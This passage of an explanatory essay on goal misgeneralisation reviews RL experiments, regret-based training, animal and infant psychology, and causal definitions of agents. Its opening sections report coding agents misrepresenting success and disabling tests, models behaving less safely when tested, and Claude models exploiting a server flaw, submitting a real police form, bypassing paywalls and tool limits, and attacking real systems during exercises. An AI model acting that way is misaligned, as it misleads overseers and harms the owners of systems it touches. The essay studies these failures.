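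The rates are lower in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found serious misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it anyway, which is hard to attribute to a misunderstanding.

Models can also misjudge what a test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models behaved less safely in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, and a correct purpose had the opposite effect from an incorrect one. Some apparent disregard for safety may therefore come from a wrong guess about what the testers want.

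### Unintended actions on real systems

In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, the company describes four kinds of action by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
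- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal effects in the real world.

The last two kinds are like the robot finding a way round the trolley, except that somebody put the obstacle there on purpose. A request to fetch a document may not mention fees or access limits, so an agent that bypasses them can still satisfy the request as written. The agent probably noticed the restriction, since it found another route, but it may have mistaken it for a technical fault. Anthropic's brief descriptions of these categories don't show whether it did.

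According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send a police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields empty. The model may not have understood that submitting a real form has real consequences, but the message alone can't show this.

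Anthropic has stronger evidence about some more serious incidents from earlier in 2026, in which models took offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models did nothing except try to solve the exercise, and in some cases they tried to stop. In a September assessment, Anthropic reported editing the transcript of one incident to add stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, although it acknowledged a higher chance of doing real harm, so mistaking a real system for a simulated one can't fully explain its behaviour.

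## Goal misgeneralisation when the reward is correct

A robot trained with a correct reward may still go to desk 4 after Dana has moved. Researchers have produced this failure many times in video games and simulated mazes, where they wrote the reward themselves and knew it was correct. They have also proved that choosing training situations differently prevents the failure, under assumptions that are easier to meet in a maze than in an office.

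### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco and colleagues, considers an agent trained to maximise a reward R and then moved to an environment unlike the training one. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent now earns little of R because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward R′. In a capability failure, the agent earns little of R because it no longer does anything sensible. For example, a robot that drives smoothly to Dana's old desk has misgeneralised its goal, while one that spins on the spot because the office has a new carpet has had a capability failure.

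To make "appears to optimise" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent took:

- an *agent* was trying to reach some goal, which gives the path a probability p_agt(τ), averaged over a list of possible goals;
- a *device* was following a fixed rule from what it sensed to how it moved, which gives the path a probability p_dev(τ), averaged over all such rules.

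A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. This definition was tried on artificial paths in a small grid. The figures below are negative log probabilities, so the explanation with the lower figure fits better.

| Path after the goal or the starting point has moved | As an agent | As a device |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 |
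| At random, then along a memorised route if it comes across one | 72 | 69 |
| Straight to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

These three paths are close to those of the desk-seeker, the route-repeater and the Dana-seeker, and the test classifies only the second as having no goal. But the test needs a list of possible goals, and Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they also don't specify how little reward counts as "low".

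Shah and colleagues add the condition that the model must be *capable* of the intended goal in the new setting. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, would make it perform the task well there. The model's behaviour must also achieve some other goal instead of the intended one. Suppose the robot's camera is too coarse to tell one face from another. Its trip to desk 4 could be goal misgeneralisation under the first definition but not under the second, because a little tuning wouldn't let it find Dana. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and "a little tuning" is vague.

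Their definition also covers learners that use neither rewards nor neural networks. In one example, an assistant that books flights for Alice infers the weights she puts on price, stops and night flights from two of her past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant settles on 1, −5 and 2, which explain both choices equally well because each time she chose the only flight without a stop. It then books her an expensive night flight.

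### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to show this failure. They adapted games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically. They trained each agent on 100,000 levels, then changed one thing about the game.

| Reward | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a coin | The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level | The coin can be anywhere | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
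| Reaching some cheese in a maze | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reaching a yellow line in a maze | The line can be anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

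An agent that sees only a few levels tends to memorise a series of button presses, which fails as soon as anything changes. Because these agents trained on varied levels, they learned to jump over obstacles and find their way through mazes they had never seen, but they used those skills to get to the wrong place.

Unlike corners, keys are a means to the reward. When chests are plentiful, every extra key leads to another open chest, so an agent can do very well by looking for keys and opening whatever chests it meets. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to get them. Sometimes it even tried to collect the pictures of its own keys displayed in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suspect that agents favour proxies that are simpler than the real goal or that they reach more often. This fits what is known about why some equally rewarded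 goals are more likely to be learned than others.

Choosing the yellow gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtained the same result in a simpler maze. It also notes that even an agent that moves at random usually bumps into one of the objects before time runs out, so experimenters have to measure what an agent prefers separately from how well it navigates.

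In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to fetch objects such as a red cross. The agents mostly generalised by shape, so such networks do not always prefer colour.

### Following the wrong partner

The most striking example from Shah and colleagues is a failure that nobody set out to produce. Another team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed each time. The agent gained reward for visiting a correct sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. A partner that knew the order was often present, so the agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

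Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it round the obstacles from one penalty to the next and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one whose capabilities fail. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, its capabilities did fail, and it got stuck near the edge of the map and incurred very little penalty.

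An agent can also bring about the new situation itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step games in a grid world with apples to eat, monsters to avoid and shields that destroy monsters. Monsters were nearly always present in games that short, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step games did not do this.

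Another agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. It learned continuously, with no separate test phase. As its skill improved, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all of them were gone, it never recovered. The feedback it received after cutting down the trees was correct in both versions, but in the second it came too late to help.

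### How many distinguishing cases are enough

Adding training cases that distinguish the intended goal from others usually helps, and sometimes very few are enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin, and randomising more levels helped more. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin always somewhere in the last fifth of the level. Their agent then found coins anywhere in the level, even where it had never seen one.

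The problem was harder to fix with the cheese. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent improved, but it kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

A manager can use this remedy only after thinking of the right thing to vary. If Dana occasionally moves without anyone planning it, those runs may be too rare to make a difference.

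### When rare cases are too rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when this can happen. They call each possible set-up of the environment a *level* and compare a true goal with a proxy goal:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than C.

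The share of levels that are C-distinguishing is α in training and β in use. The rest are non-distinguishing. The danger arises when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Training rarely finds the best policy, so the paper's first theorem assumes that it can stop at any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. The theorem is that if all returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and its true return there is more than βC below the best.

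In this example, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. Dana is away from desk 4 in one training run in a hundred, but on nine days in ten after a reorganisation.

| | Dana is elsewhere | Desk-seeker's average return | Best possible | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1% of runs | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Use | 90% of days | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 |

A shortfall of 0.01 is within the tolerance, so training can end with the desk-seeker. The reward correctly penalised the desk-seeker for every failed delivery, but there were too few failures to push the shortfall above the tolerance.

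This theorem shows only what can happen. Other policies, including the Dana-seeker, are also within the tolerance, and the theorem leaves out the biases that lead a real network to one or the other. An engineer also can't look up the value of ε for a training run. The large effect of 2% of random coins suggests that training can make good use of rare mistakes, at least in that game.

### Training where the agent falls furthest short

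Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the training levels by the agent's regret instead. The *regret* of a policy in a level is the best return any policy could get there minus the return this policy gets. An adversary searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, the agent trains on those, and the process repeats. The objective, called *minimax expected regret*, is to make the policy's worst regret as small as possible.

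Their second theorem is that any policy within ε of this aim is also within ε of the best true return in use, however the mixture of levels has changed. The reasoning is short:

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle do the best thing in every level. Its regret would be 0 everywhere.
2. The smallest possible worst regret is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level.
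3. Whatever mixture of levels the policy meets, its average regret is then at most ε too.

The desk-seeker has a regret of 1 whenever Dana is at desk 9. This happens on only one run in a hundred, but the adversary can choose it every time.

Most of the theorem's strength comes from its premise, since a policy that does nearly as well as possible in every level must also do so in the distinguishing ones. The theorem is valuable because the adversary needs no information about the proxy and only has to detect that the agent could have done better. If the agent can't see which level it is in, the guarantee is weaker by the regret that no policy could avoid.

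An adversary that minimised return would be less useful, because it might always choose days when Dana is on leave. No robot can deliver the parcel to her on those days, so there is nothing to learn about finding her. An adversary that maximised regret would not choose them, because their regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the levels with the lowest return can leave the wrong goal in place when some levels offer little return to any agent.

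### Where the method worked and where it failed

They tested the idea in three grid mazes. A mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner, for cheese that is usually on a dish, or for keys to open chests. In the last game, the ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and most of the distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with some runs at zero. They compared three ways of choosing levels:

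- *domain randomisation*, the standard method, which draws levels from a fixed distribution;
- *prioritised level replay*, which stores the levels with the highest regret found so far and trains on those;
- *ACCEL*, which also makes small random changes to the stored levels and keeps the results if their regret is high.

To learn the intended goal, domain randomisation needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing ones in the corner and key games, and 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked below that. The best results came from ACCEL when the experimenters supplied the true regret, which they calculated by solving each maze with a separate algorithm. ACCEL then learned the intended goal in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels tested above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

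Most real tasks can't be solved separately, so the adversary normally has to estimate the regret. In these experiments, it took the highest return the agent had achieved in a level and subtracted the agent's current average. This estimate worked badly in the key game, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by luck. The estimated regret is small in any level where the agent has never done well, so the adversary ignores the levels it should choose.

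The regret-based methods also failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare. Level replay can't store a level it has never drawn. ACCEL had the same limit in the main experiments because its changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When its changes could do this, ACCEL learned the intended goal even when the original training levels included no distinguishing ones.

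Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can reach the distinguishing levels, for example in a simulator, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Both assumptions matter outside a maze. They acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in unusual cases, and the adversary could make such an error worse. Suppose the camera mistakes a certain visitor for Dana. On a day when Dana is on leave, a robot that keeps the parcel earns 0 when it could have earned 1 by giving it to the visitor. Its regret is 1, so the adversary would keep choosing this day until the robot learned to give the visitor the parcel.

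If training can't include the cases that distinguish the intended goal from others, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several policies that all fit the training data and deferring to a person when the policies disagree. But an agent that acts only when all the policies agree may ask far too often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning in the test levels without rewards behaved correctly.

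*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies agents that set their own targets while planning. These agents often treat impossible targets as reachable, and teaching them to reject such targets improved their performance. The same training wouldn't be enough for the delivery robot, because desk 4 is easy to reach.

### Whether "the wrong goal" only describes a bad policy

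A sceptic could object that all these agents just have bad policies, and that saying they pursued the wrong goal adds nothing. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation is the best one for some reward, so whenever an agent fails, we can attribute a goal to it afterwards. For example, we could say that the agent with the upside-down view had the goal of sitting at the edge of the map.

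Some published descriptions of agents' goals look fitted to the results. Langosco and colleagues describe the key-collecting agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". Shah and colleagues place the shield-collecting agent somewhere between the intended goal and the wrong one.

But a description of an agent's goal can also predict what the agent will do next, so a test can show the description to be false. In ordinary levels of the coin game, the agent's behaviour looks the same whether it is trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going through it every time, so it was trying to move right.

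That experiment also complicates the idea that an agent has one goal. Besides the part that chose actions, the network had a *critic*, which estimated future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and they were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. So the two parts had learned different proxies from the same correct reward.

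Brown and Young tested the predictive value of goals on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to fetch one kind of object, or first one kind and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs that 24 objects can form. If an agent values the objects consistently, we can give each of them a score such that

P(the agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

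They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more frequent choice in the rest, with 89.7% accuracy. Training did not require the choices to be this predictable, because the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects. Since 24 scores predicted the other choices so well, attributing goals to the agents does more than redescribe choices already seen.

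They could also predict the preferences from an agent's training history. In their model, each colour and shape has a value, and training on an object raises the values of its features until they add up to a fixed total. Suppose that total is 8 and an agent learns all features equally easily. Training on a red diamond gives 4 to red and 4 to diamonds. If the agent then trains on a red cross, red already supplies 4 of the 8 points, so red and crosses gain only 2 each.

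| | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red diamonds | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| After further training on red crosses | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The agent now values diamonds more than crosses, although its latest training rewarded only crosses. Brown and Young saw both effects in their real agents, where old preferences survived later training and a feature shared by the two goals hindered the learning of new ones. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the differences. All the agents used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze, and each had only one training run.

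The sceptic is right that none of this requires the agent to contain a representation of its goal. Looking inside the network, as researchers have done with the maze agent, provides a separate kind of evidence. Even without that evidence, knowing that the robot seeks desk 4 lets the manager predict what it will do when a trolley blocks the corridor, which wouldn't be possible from knowing only that it has a bad policy.

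### Language models

An early example from Shah and colleagues involved no training on rewards. They gave Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, ten sample conversations in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Gopher did well on sums with one or three unknowns. But when asked for 6 + 2, it first replied "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. It had learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

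It is harder to be sure that the reward was correct for models that companies have trained to be helpful. InstructGPT, a model from OpenAI, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training included few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

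Experimenters can avoid this uncertainty by building the failure themselves, as Barzdukas and colleagues did with their mixtures of policies. Rewarding correct answers under one label destroyed performance under another. The same pattern appeared in a variant where the unhelpful policy gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing to answer. This looks more like pursuing a goal than refusing does, because it takes as much knowledge as answering correctly. The pattern also appeared without artificial labels, when the two kinds of task were reading comprehension and science questions.

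Another of their experiments shows that training on a variety of labels can still fail to generalise to other labels. They built a model from twenty policies, each of which answered questions under three of six labels and refused the rest. Rewarding correct answers under three labels raised accuracy under those labels to about 60% and cut it to zero under the other three. Training on half the labels had selected the one policy that answered exactly that half. The mixture contained no policy that answered under all six, though an ordinary model may well contain one.

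Models that act as agents have more opportunity to go wrong, because a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions before anyone notices. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers two remedies. The first is to use *process reward models*, which score each step of a model's reasoning and not just the final answer. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge each step on its own. It doesn't show that they would detect an agent whose steps are all sound but lead to the wrong goal. The second is to train the model on written principles, which makes it less dependent on a narrow reward. According to the review, the experiments it cites have not established that this works for long tasks.

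## Tests that separate pursuing a goal from repeating a procedure

Psychologists were trying to distinguish pursuing a goal from repeating a procedure long before anyone trained a neural network. Rats and infants can't say what their goals are, so experimenters train them, change one thing and watch what they do next. Some of the best-known results have failed to replicate in other laboratories, and several have rival explanations. Researchers have since written formal versions of the tests for machines, whose internal workings they can also examine.

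### Changing the route

In the 1940s, the American psychologists Clark Hull and Edward Tolman disagreed about what a rat learns in a maze. Hull thought that training strengthens links between stimuli and movements. Tolman thought that a rat learns where things are and comes to expect food in a certain place. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes the experiments that followed.

Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish (1946) started rats from the north arm of a plus-shaped maze on some trials and from the south arm on others. For one group, the food was always in the same place, so the rats had to turn right from one arm and left from the other. For the other group, the food moved so that the same turn always led to it. All eight rats in the first group learned the task within eight trials, while five of the eight in the second still hadn't learned it after 72 trials.

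Going to a place was evidently easier to learn than making a turn. But the delivery robot's training left both possibilities open, and this experiment doesn't show which a rat learns when either would work. Blodgett and McCutchan tested that by always starting their rats in the same arm and leaving the food in the same place. The only landmark was a reflective disc outside the maze. When they moved the disc to the other side of the room, most of the rats still made their usual turn. Later versions of the test leave the room unchanged and start the rat from the opposite arm, where its usual turn takes it away from the food.

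Both results hold under the right conditions. According to Goodman, rats tend to learn places in a room full of landmarks and turns in a bare one. Stress favours turns, and long training usually does too. Mark Packard and James McGaugh (1996) found that their longer-trained rats still remembered the place. Most of these rats made their usual turn, but they went to the old location again when the experimenters temporarily switched off a brain region called the caudate nucleus. An animal can therefore have both a procedure and the knowledge to do without it, and a test shows only which of the two guides its behaviour at the time.

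A rat that goes to the right place isn't repeating a turn, but like the desk-seeker, it may be heading for that location whether or not anything it wants is there.

Tolman's more famous experiment has been harder to replicate. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats on a winding route to food, then blocked it and offered them 18 straight paths. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, report that 19 of 53 rats chose the path that led almost directly to where the food had been, about twice as many as took the next most popular path. But they also reviewed 47 similar experiments with rats, squirrel monkeys and people, and found that subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32%, subjects favoured the paths next to the blocked route. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting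 in a replication and extension*, which tested people in a virtual version, did not support the original conclusion either. These failures are evidence against a detailed mental map, but we can infer little from them about goals, because a rat can want the food without knowing which direction it is in.

### Changing what the outcome is worth

A rat that presses a lever for food may press because pressing brings food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) separated these explanations by changing the food's value to the rat. Hungry rats earned one type of food by pressing a lever and received another type regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food by making them ill after they ate it. The control rats learned an aversion to the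 free food instead.

All the rats then had access to the lever again, but it no longer produced anything. Those with an aversion to the earned food pressed it less. Because the lever delivered no pellets, the rats couldn't learn during the test that pressing now had a nasty result. They had to combine two things they had learned at different times, that pressing the lever brought this food and that the food made them ill. The control group had been ill too, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

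Long training can remove the effect. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had earned 100 rewards, but kept pressing as before if they had earned 500. Dickinson explained this by arguing that a rat new to the task presses at varying rates and gets more food when it presses more. A well-trained rat presses steadily, so it no longer finds out what happens when it doesn't press, and it stops representing the food as a result of pressing.

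Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) found some support for this in preschool children. Each of two actions played a different video clip. During training, some children could choose between the actions, while others had only one available at a time. After the children watched one clip until they tired of it, the first group preferred the action that played the other clip, while the second group showed no preference. Both groups had performed the actions equally often in training, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. The delivery robot's training has the same weakness as the second group's, since all thousand of its runs went to desk 4.

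A habit in this sense can persist even when the animal dislikes the outcome. In *Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 experiment, rats learned which lever to press for pellets at each of two signals. Rats that had become ill after eating the pellets ate far fewer of them, but they pressed as much as healthy rats while the levers delivered no pellets. They pressed less only once the levers delivered pellets again.

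Habits are harder to induce in people, at least in a laboratory. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* reports five failed attempts to do so through long training, using variants of four published methods. At the time, only one published study had succeeded. People obviously have habits, so the attempts probably failed because a few sessions of an unfamiliar task aren't enough to form one, or because people in an experiment keep paying attention to what they are doing.

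In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Heyes and Dickinson argued that an action is goal-directed only if it depends on the current value of the outcome and on knowledge that the action causes the outcome. To test for this knowledge, an experimenter has to change what the action does. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger put hungry chicks in a runway where a food bowl moved away twice as fast as they approached it and came towards them twice as fast as they retreated, so they had to walk away from the food to eat. The chicks kept running after it, which suggests that even behaviour that looks very purposeful can fail this test.

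### What children take from a demonstration

A learner watching someone else has to work out which parts of the performance matter. Andrew Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried and failed to do five simple things, such as pulling apart a toy dumbbell. When the infants got the objects, they completed about four of the five acts, as many as infants who had watched the adult succeed. Infants who had seen neither the failures nor the successes completed about one. Infants who were only repeating the procedure would have copied the adult's hands slipping off the dumbbell.

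In a second experiment, a mechanical device with pincers slipped off the dumbbell in the same way. Only 10% of infants then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60% of those who had watched a person. Meltzoff concluded that infants see a person's movements as attempts to do something.

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) suggested a simpler explanation, that the infants may have discovered what the objects could do without working out what the adult wanted. A failed attempt also draws attention to the right parts of an object and brings them close together. The researchers found that 19-month-olds who saw only the parts placed near each other did about as well as those who saw the failures. This explanation fits the pincer results less well, although the strange machine may simply have distracted the infants.

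*Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants* (2002), by György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király, varied the apparent reason for using an unusual method. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. For some infants, her hands were free. For others, she was holding a blanket around herself as if she were cold. A week later, 69% of the first group used their foreheads, but only 21% of the second did. The paper interprets the difference as evidence that the infants considered why she had used her forehead. The blanket explained why she hadn't used her hands, so infants who saw it treated the forehead method as replaceable. When her hands were free, she presumably had some other reason to use her head.

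Two later studies offered explanations that don't depend on infants understanding the adult's reasons. Paulus and colleagues (2011) pointed out that infants need to put their hands on the table to lean forward, so they can match the posture of an adult whose hands rest there but not of one who is clutching a blanket. Beisert and colleagues (2012) suggested that the blanket distracted the infants. When infants were given time to get used to it first, they copied the forehead touch as often from an adult whose hands were occupied as from one whose hands were free. This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, because the adult with occupied hands still had a reason to use her head.

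Three- to four-year-old children copy steps that have no use. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed children of this age and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it through an opening in the front to get the reward. With an opaque box, the chimpanzees copied both steps. With a transparent box, they could see that the stick hit a barrier, and they mostly left out the first step. The children copied both steps with either box.

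One possible interpretation is that the chimpanzees understood the purpose and the children learned only a procedure. Derek Lyons and colleagues (2007) argued for a similar view. They trained children to point out silly steps and told them not to copy any, but the children copied them anyway. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be causes of the result.

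Other experiments suggest that the children thought the task was to do something the way people around them do it. Kenward and colleagues (2011) asked preschoolers about a useless step they had copied. Most said that people should do it, but few could say what it was for. Keupp and colleagues (2013) found that children protested when a puppet left out such a step, and protested more if the adult had presented the method, rather than the result, as the point of the activity. If the method is part of the task, leaving out a step is a mistake even when the reward comes out of the box. The office manager who cares about the new carpet has a similar standard.

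Copying everything is also sensible for a child who can't tell which steps matter. An extra poke with a stick takes almost no effort, but the child could lose the reward by leaving out an essential step. To find out whether a child has missed the purpose, an experimenter would have to make the useless step prevent the result, or make it take a lot of time or effort, and see whether the child still performs it.

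### A causal definition of an agent

The experiment with the chicks changed how an action affects the world. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses such changes to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

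Their example is a mouse on an icy floor, with one square to its left and one to its right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the cheese moves to the left 90% of the time, or the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns of either change and switches sides is adapting to what its actions do.

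The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, so another test is needed to tell its goal from its means. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse stands. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

The manager could use the same test on the delivery robots. First, Dana moves away, so going to desk 4 no longer gets the parcel to her. Then the manager swaps which corridor leads to desk 4. A robot seeking desk 4 that knows about both changes takes the other corridor. A robot seeking Dana responds to the swap only if it affects the way to her.

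But the test has to use changes that the trained robot can perceive and respond to without further training. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat isn't an agent, since it won't adapt if somebody turns the heater into a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently. Similarly, most policies from reinforcement learning aren't agents once training stops, but the training process is. We can't include the training process when we ask which goal a robot has learned. If the manager retrained the desk-seeker with Dana at desk 9, it would learn to go to desk 9, but that adaptation would reflect the reward and the new training runs, and retraining would have replaced the robot we wanted to test.

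The proof that the method correctly identifies agents also assumes that agents choose the best available policy after every change and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. Real learners don't reliably meet either condition, so a robot that fails to adapt may still have a goal but be bad at pursuing it.

Other researchers prefer a measure to a yes-or-no definition. Orseau and colleagues (2018) ask whether a system's behaviour can be described more briefly by attributing a goal to it. Research on goal misgeneralisation compares agents and devices in a similar way. Kenton and colleagues object that a single left-or-right choice is too short to compress, and that the rock's behaviour would fit a goal by accident.

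MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), ask how much better a goal predicts choices than guessing does. For a single choice among n options, let V(a) be how well option a serves the goal, and let p(a) be proportional to exp(β × V(a)), where a larger β means more reliable pursuit. The score is the highest average, over all values of β, of

log₂ p(a) + log₂ n,

where a is the option that the system actually chose. With two desks, a robot that always goes to Dana scores 1 bit for the goal of reaching her, the most possible. One that finds her 75% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

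The score depends on the situations used to measure it. In training, the desk-seeker scores 1 bit for reaching desk 4 and 1 bit for reaching Dana. If Dana spends half her days at desk 9, the desk-seeker still scores 1 bit for the desk but 0 for Dana. The measure still requires cases that distinguish the goals, but it shows how strongly those cases favour one goal over another.

### What success under many changes requires

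Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well after enough different changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A *causal model* describes which things influence which others and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the results of an intervention as well as which things usually occur together.

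Suppose a robot has to guess where Dana is, and earns 1 for a correct guess. She sits at desk 4 with probability y and at desk 9 otherwise. Somebody then moves her to desk 9 with probability m, and the robot knows m. Guessing desk 4 is best while (1 − m)y is more than a half. If an observer sees the robot switch its guess at m = 0.375, then y must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The observer can calculate this probability from the point where the robot's decision changes, even though the robot never states it. The proof uses mixtures of interventions in this way to recover every part of the model.

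Changes can also show which of two things causes the other. Suppose the lamp on desk 4 is on whenever Dana is there. Perhaps she switches it on, or perhaps the receptionist seats her wherever a lamp is lit. Records of lamps and seating would look the same in both cases. But if a cleaner switches on the lamp, the robot should ignore it in the first case and use it to find Dana in the second. A robot that gets this right must have information that the records don't contain.

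The theorem says that for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, the best policies after every such change determine the complete causal model of whatever influences the agent's score. If the agent falls slightly short of the best score, the model is approximate, and for small shortfalls the error grows in proportion. Richens and Everitt also recovered models from simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, and made more errors when they allowed the agents more regret. The main assumptions are demanding:

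- The agent does well after every *local intervention*, which changes one variable by a rule that ignores the others, and after every mixture of such interventions. This includes changes to variables that the agent can't observe.
- Its decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that determine its score. Guessing where Dana sits qualifies, but steering a robot through an office doesn't.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single choice is always right.

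*General Agents Need World Models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that carry out long sequences of actions towards goals they are given.

The manager can't use the 2024 theorem to find out which goal a robot learned, because the theorem assumes that the score is known and the objective doesn't change. If an agent does well at finding Dana after every change to the office, that success already shows that it isn't heading for desk 4. The theorem adds only that the agent must know a lot about the office. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model is enough to pursue any objective in the same environment, so a robot with the wrong goal, such as reaching desk 4, could know just as much.

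In the paper, "learned" means that somebody could work out the causal model from the agent's policy, not that anyone has found the model stored inside the agent.

### Keeping the input and changing the objective

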